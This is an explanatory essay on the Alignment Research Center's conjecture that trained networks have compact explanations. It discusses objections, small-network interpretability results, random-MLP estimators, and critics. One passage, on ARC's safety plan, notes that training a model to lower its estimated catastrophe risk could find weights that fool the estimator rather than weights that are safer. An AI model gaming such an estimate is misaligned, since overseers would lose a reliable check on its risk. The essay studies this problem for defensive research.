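One commenter thought Hilton's approach would fail for the same reason as formal proof, because any system for checking heuristic arguments must have its own Gödel sentence. Aaronson showed that a program that checks explanations and never accepts a false statement must fail to accept some true statement. But that statement is not about a circuit of fixed size. To get a statement about such a circuit, we would need a circuit that has ARC's coincidence exactly when the verifier accepts no advice about that circuit. The circuit would have to contain a simulation of the verifier reading the whole circuit, and this simulation would be larger than the circuit.

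If the construction worked against every verifier that never errs, it would prove that NP ≠ coNP, which nobody has managed to do. This is another sign that the construction doesn't carry over.

The construction does work for statements of unlimited scope. Christiano and colleagues propose a strong conjecture that every true mathematical sentence has a deductive heuristic argument for its plausibility. Aaronson's argument about plausibility implies that a single program that accepted all these arguments would also give some absurd verdicts. This does little harm, because nobody needs a correct verdict on a sentence about the program's own verdicts.

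The more practical danger of allowing mistakes is that someone can choose which arguments to present. Christiano and colleagues give examples in which cherry-picked arguments keep an estimator from reaching a reasonable answer in finite time. A proof checker doesn't have this problem, because a valid proof stays valid whatever other arguments someone leaves out.

ARC expects that ZFC can't prove its conjecture about circuits, even if the conjecture is true, because a circuit that had the coincidence by luck might have no suitable advice. For the circuits ARC suggests with n = 20, the expected number of such lucky circuits is about 10<sup>−385,000</sup>, and it shrinks as n grows. But the low odds that a lucky circuit exists don't show that the conjecture has no proof, and Dyson's and Conway's arguments have the same gap.

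ARC thinks it could realistically find a specific verifier that probably works, even if nobody can prove that it does. Once we fix the verifier and the permitted length of the advice, a computer can check the claim for each circuit size in turn, as it can check Goldbach's conjecture for each even number. So here too, showing that ZFC can't refute the claim would show that it is true.

Critics would also find it hard to produce a counterexample. One commenter noted that this would take an infinite family of circuits, because the conjecture allows the length of the advice to be any polynomial. If someone found such a family and proved that all its members have the coincidence, that proof would have a fixed length and could serve as the advice for every member, so the family would not be a counterexample. Similarly, by Chaitin's theorem, a formal system cannot prove that any particular string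 is highly complex. An ARC researcher replied that someone could still refute the conjecture indirectly, by proving that every verifier misses some circuit without identifying the circuit.

### Training as a search

Hilton's test assumes that we know how many possibilities have been searched. Training searches a great many. If we generate about a million networks with random weights and test each on the same 20 yes-or-no questions, we should expect one to answer all 20 correctly. Nothing in its weights accounts for this. In general, a search through 2<sup>k</sup> candidates can find a coincidence of k bits that has no structure behind it.

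ARC concedes the point. It imagines a training method that tries many random settings of the weights until it finds one whose average output is, by chance, much higher than a full account of the network's structure would suggest. A program that watches the training can detect this and report it to the estimator, but it has no short way to prove it.

A blind search can't produce much luck. Testing a trillion trillion networks gives about 80 bits, while finding one that fits a million random labels would take about 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> attempts. But training builds on its earlier results. Suppose a method tries 1,024 small changes in each of 1,000 rounds and keeps the best one each time. If each round could answer ten more questions correctly without losing earlier correct answers, it would get 10,000 answers right after testing only about a million networks. Each round adds only ten bits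 of luck, but real training takes very many steps.

A search for coincidences may also find structured cases instead of lucky ones, because structure may be easier to find. A commenter asked why a circuit picked at random from all those with ARC's coincidence should have an explanation. An ARC researcher replied that in experiments with small circuits, the ones picked this way had very obvious structure. We should expect this for large circuits too. When n is 20, a random draw produces any given circuit of the suggested size with a probability of at least 10<sup>−70,000</sup>, while the chance of the coincidence arising by luck is about 10<sup>−455,000</sup>. Even if only one circuit had a structure that produced the coincidence, a random search would almost certainly find it before a lucky one.

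A search finds a lucky candidate instead when lucky candidates outnumber structured ones, as they do for random questions. ARC's extreme case is a family in which each setting of the weights gives an unrelated random function. Suppose there are 1,000 bits of weights and about a million possible inputs, each with a yes-or-no output. A typical function answers yes to between 49.9% and 50.1% of the inputs. A search with unlimited computing power could examine all 2<sup>1000</sup> functions and choose the most lopsided, which would answer yes, or no, to about 51.8% of the inputs.

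Ten thousand random tests would reveal the imbalance. An estimator that knows only that the function is random would do worse. It assumes unchecked inputs are evenly split, so it has to run nearly all the million inputs to get the right answer. ARC calculates that an estimator that isn't allowed to trust an assertion of bad luck needs more time by a factor equal to the number of bits in the weights. That factor is about a thousand here but many trillions for a large language model, and ARC doesn't expect such a slowdown to be feasible.

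ARC therefore prefers to let the explanation include the unproved claim that the weights are unlucky. It argues that this is acceptable because the developers generate the explanation with a program they run alongside training, and they need that program to be accurate only on average over the randomness of training. This seems reasonable for a developer who controls the whole process, but someone who receives only the finished weights could not check the claim.

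It also changes ARC's claim. In 2022 Christiano wanted an explanation that went beyond the fact that training had selected the weights, but that fact may be the only explanation available for the part of a network's performance that comes from luck.

Selection is also part of ARC's plan for making models safe, which is to train a model until its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe is low enough. Such training could lower the estimate by making the model safer, or by finding weights for which the estimate happens to be too low. ARC says the plan needs an "adversarially robust" estimator, meaning one that stays accurate when models are trained to lower its estimates.

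## How far explanations of real networks have been compressed

If every trained model has a compact explanation, as ARC claims, then researchers should be able to find one for a small enough network. They have tried this on networks with ten to several thousand weights and measured how much of each network's behaviour their explanations account for.

### Compact proofs for a small transformer

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights, the steps it uses to turn inputs into outputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used it to write proofs about networks' accuracy. Someone who understands the steps should be able to prove that a network is accurate without running it on every input, so a short proof of high accuracy is a sign of a good explanation.

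Researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to pick out the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has 8,320 weights. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of the roughly 17 million possible lists of four numbers.

Each of these transformers has one attention head, which takes a weighted average of information about the items in the list. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer just below it, so the largest number dominates the average and the head copies it to the output. The order of the list hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues deleted the part of the attention calculation that depends on position, average accuracy stayed at 99.9%. Copying is unreliable only for numbers up to about 6, which affects about one list in 7,000.

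They then wrote 102 kinds of proof that differ in how much of this mechanism they use. The table gives four of them, with averages over all 151 models.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it runs the model on every list) | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| The fact that the head takes an average | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
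| The whole mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The whole mechanism, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The second proof uses the fact that if the model is right about certain simpler lists, it must also be right about their mixtures. The simpler lists contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. This reduces the work by a factor of about four million and loses less than five points of accuracy.

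To avoid going through the combinations of three numbers, the third proof has to assume the worst about everything the mechanism leaves out, and the guarantee falls to 70%. The fourth row shows how much depends on small technical choices. If two quantities depend on the same number, taking the worst case of each separately may assume two different values for that number, which makes the guarantee lower than it needs to be. The third proof reduces this loss by first moving most of the shared dependence into one of the quantities.

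The last column counts the values someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour completely, if the proof's assumptions about its structure are right. For the shortest proofs, this is roughly the number of weights in the model. ARC would accept an explanation of that length, but the explanation here leaves almost 30 points of accuracy unproved. Testing the model on ten thousand random lists would give a much better estimate of its accuracy, though without a guarantee.

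Gross and colleagues also compared proofs that took the same amount of computation across the 151 models. The closer a model's attention came to depending only on the size of the numbers, the higher the accuracy they could guarantee. This supports their idea that the strength of a proof measures how well an explanation fits the network.

### Structureless noise

The attention calculation multiplies several tables of weights together. The product has one dominant pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, which favours larger numbers. Gross and colleagues tried to reduce the computation by replacing each table with its own dominant pattern and calculating an upper limit on the effect of what was left over. The leftovers were small, but the explanation did not rule out that they combined in the worst possible way, so the limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual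 error and the guarantee was worthless.

Simple addition has the same problem. A thousand errors of size 1 with unrelated signs typically add up to about 32, but in the worst case they add up to 1,000. In a network with many layers, each layer can magnify the gap between the typical and worst-case totals.

Gross and colleagues call these leftovers structureless noise. They speculate that in many cases no short, human-readable description exists of why such errors don't build up. Their own proofs failed when they treated the tables separately, while multiplying out the tables confirms, with more computation, that the errors stay small. This doesn't show that no short description exists. They also couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they had no detailed account of how the weights copy.

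Even if there is no short proof, the presumption of independence may give a short heuristic argument that the errors are unrelated and so mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic ones in future work, and ARC, which funded the project, has focused on heuristic estimates.

The method has since become a general way to score explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a program that takes a network's weights and any proposed explanation and returns a guaranteed level of performance. The guarantee measures how accurate the explanation is, and the amount of computation needed to produce the guarantee measures how simple the explanation is.

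### Networks with random weights

ARC's main published result is about its layer-by-layer method for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) compare the method with sampling, which averages the outputs of many random test runs. They use multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next.

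They prove that, for networks whose units apply polynomials, their method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the number of units in a layer. This holds for a fixed number of layers and a high enough precision. Their experiments use a more common kind of unit, which replaces negative values with zero, and compare the method's estimates with the average of about 17 billion runs.

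With 256 units in each layer and two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the best versions of the method are around 1,000 times better than sampling for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, they are 10 to 100 times better. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version, which tracks how units vary together in groups of up to four, does worse than sampling, though the theory predicts that it would do better than sampling again in wider networks.

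When Wu and colleagues removed two corrections from the method, one of which deals with how each unit varies with itself, the error no longer shrank as the layers got wider. So the assumption that anything left uncalculated is negligible can fail even in a random network.

The method does especially well on rare events, which matter most for ARC's plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe. In one test, the network outputs 1 if a certain value is greater than 3 and 0 otherwise. With enough computation for 5,695 sample runs, sampling does worse than always guessing zero if the event is rarer than one in 5,695. For events 100 times rarer than that, the new method's typical error was still below 30% of the true probability.

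The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimized the code. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, which worked slightly less well than ordinary training.

These results show that one can predict a random network's average output with less computation than running it takes, but they don't test the claim about trained models. The method assumes that the units' values follow a bell curve, then corrects for the simplest departures from it. The Alignment Research Center explains that this doesn't carry over to trained models because training can make particular, more complicated departures important, and there are far too many of these to track them all.

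ARC hopes that an explanation could list the departures that matter, with a small update after each training step. It has tried this on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained, and in 2025 it reported "substantial progress". The explanation would be tables of coefficients, which are short enough if the hidden layer is wide enough. But ARC had not finished working out how to calculate the average output from the tables, and the results weren't ready to publish.

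In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the random case to the public with a contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The contest is "white-box" because contestants see the weights. According to jamesrahenry, in *predicting a network without running*, the networks have 32 layers of 256 units, much deeper than those in ARC's paper. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, says that ARC's methods break down as depth grows, and calls good methods for trained networks "remarkably hard".

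### Trained networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

The best direct test of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) claim is a collection of tiny trained networks that it released in January 2026. *AlgZoo* describes these networks, which have 8 to 1,408 weights and are trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. An explanation here is an estimate of a network's accuracy based on the structure of its weights. ARC compares the estimate's error with that of sampling, and also adds up the explanation's surprise in bits. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training put into the weights.

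The smallest network it discusses has ten weights. It reads two numbers one after the other and should point to the smaller one, but it's wrong about once in 13,000 tries. ARC's researchers used their analysis to write a version by hand that is never wrong. If the numbers are a and b, one of its two units ends up with b − a and the other with a − b, with negative values replaced by zero. So the first unit is positive when a is smaller, and the second when b is smaller.

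The trained network does nearly the same thing. ARC divides all possible pairs of numbers into six regions. In each region, the difference between the network's two outputs is a fixed positive multiple of the first number minus a fixed positive multiple of the second. In four regions it's enough to know which multiple is larger. The other two contain the pairs whose numbers are equal or nearly equal, and there the multiples must be almost the same, which they are, to about one part in 2,000.

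ARC has found a compact explanation of this network. It takes about 40 bits, while storing the ten weights at the usual 32 bits each takes 320. Of the 40 bits, checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights takes 14, comparing the multiples in the four regions takes 4, and checking the near-equality in the other two takes about 22. ARC thinks training plausibly supplied about 40 bits of selection. The estimate also takes only a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

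The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC roughly matched sampling by using approximate symmetries in the weights to avoid repeating similar checks. It says it "more-or-less" understands this network fully, but is less sure than it is about the previous one.

A third network, with 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC understands five of its sixteen hidden units. Each tracks the largest number seen so far or a related quantity, such as how far the latest number falls below the largest of the others. ARC used the same idea to build a 22-unit network by hand that is right 99% of the time, so the task has a short solution, but the trained network may not use it. Most of the other eleven units have too many strong connections to separate out, and ARC can't turn what it knows into a good estimate of the network's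 accuracy.

Checking region by region, as in the ten-weight network, would eventually explain the larger one too. But the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so in deeper networks the surprise from checking them would far exceed the information the weights can hold. This doesn't rule out a more compact explanation.

According to the Alignment Research Center, even matching sampling on the 432-weight network would be a major research breakthrough. Hilton (2026) still called these models uninterpreted in an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, and no post listed on the center's website in November 2026 announced a solution for trained networks.

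ARC's failure with this network is evidence that compact explanations are hard to find, since the network is tiny and has been public since January. It is weaker evidence that none exists, because ARC started from the finished weights and now expects to need a record of how the structure arose during training.

### Scores for larger networks

For networks the size of a language model, researchers use looser scores. One is description length, the number of bits needed to write an explanation down. In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues developed a method that splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. It favours simple components and tries to use few of them for any one input, which they describe as minimizing the description length of the network's mechanisms. In small test networks, the method found the mechanisms they expected. This shows that the score can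 pick out a compact explanation where one exists, but it doesn't show that larger networks have one.

Another score is the share of a network's performance that remains when researchers replace part of the network with their explanation. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic replaced some of the calculations in an 18-layer language model with a large set of units that are easier to interpret. On a varied set of prompts, the modified model's top prediction for the next word matched the original's about half the time. This score doesn't penalize long explanations, and this one used millions of units, so it was partial and not compressed.

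An explanation can also have a high recovered share and still be incomplete. In the transformers that find the largest number, removing the position-dependent part of attention didn't reduce accuracy. Yet a proof using the whole mechanism could guarantee only 70% accuracy. The guarantee is lower because the score measures the effect of removing a part, while the proof has to show that the leftover parts can never combine to cause an error.

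### Wolfram's minimal models

The failures so far might mean that there is often no short explanation to find. Wolfram begins his 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* by complaining that nobody has a "scientific big picture" of what happens inside neural networks. He looked for one by making the networks as simple as he could. In some of his models, each cell in a grid uses one of two fixed rules to compute its next state from its neighbours. Training changes the rule at a random place and keeps the change if the result is no worse.

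These grids can learn tasks such as keeping a pattern alive for a chosen number of steps, but the finished grids show no plan that anyone could describe. Wolfram Media's description of the essay, *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning*, summarizes his conclusion as the idea that machine learning relies on "the natural complexity of the computational universe" instead of carefully engineered structures. On this view, training picks out a complicated process that happens to do the job, and nobody should expect an explanation of how it works.

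The grids show that a system can learn without a mechanism that people can describe step by step, but not that it lacks a compact explanation in ARC's sense. If one grid in a thousand kept its pattern alive for exactly the right time, a search through a few thousand grids would probably find one by luck, and Hilton's version of the no-coincidence principle doesn't imply that there is a reason for that. Wolfram's models would count against ARC only if a grid did something far more surprising than the search that found it and the length of its description could account for.

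Networks trained in the ordinary way sometimes have a mechanism that people can describe. All 151 transformers learned to attend to larger numbers and copy them, and five units in ARC's 432-weight network track maximums. But Wolfram's picture fits the parts that remain unexplained, which are the structureless noise in the transformers and the eleven tangled units in ARC's network.

### Whether large networks are too complex

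In 2025 two other critics, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, called the search for mechanisms in AI models misguided. They compared large networks to other complex systems, such as the weather, whose behaviour doesn't reduce to a few simple mechanisms. They recommended studying patterns across a whole network instead of working up from its smallest parts.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) largely agrees with them about what people can understand, so it settles for explanations that only a program can use. It therefore describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability.

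This reply defends ARC's claim against the argument about complexity, but it makes the claim harder to test. If people can't read an explanation, the only evidence for it would be a program that uses it to make good estimates. ARC has such programs for wide, shallow networks with random weights, and its hand analysis works for trained networks with up to about 32 weights.

ARC also thinks researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. It argues that explaining a few hundred weights probably has to become easy before anyone can explain billions. That is reasonable advice, but it is no reason to expect the attempt to succeed.

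The critics haven't shown that large networks lack compact explanations either. To show that even the 432-weight network has no explanation as short as its weights, they would have to rule out every possible explanation of up to about 14,000 bits. This is much like proving that a string is incompressible, and nobody has done it for any of these networks.
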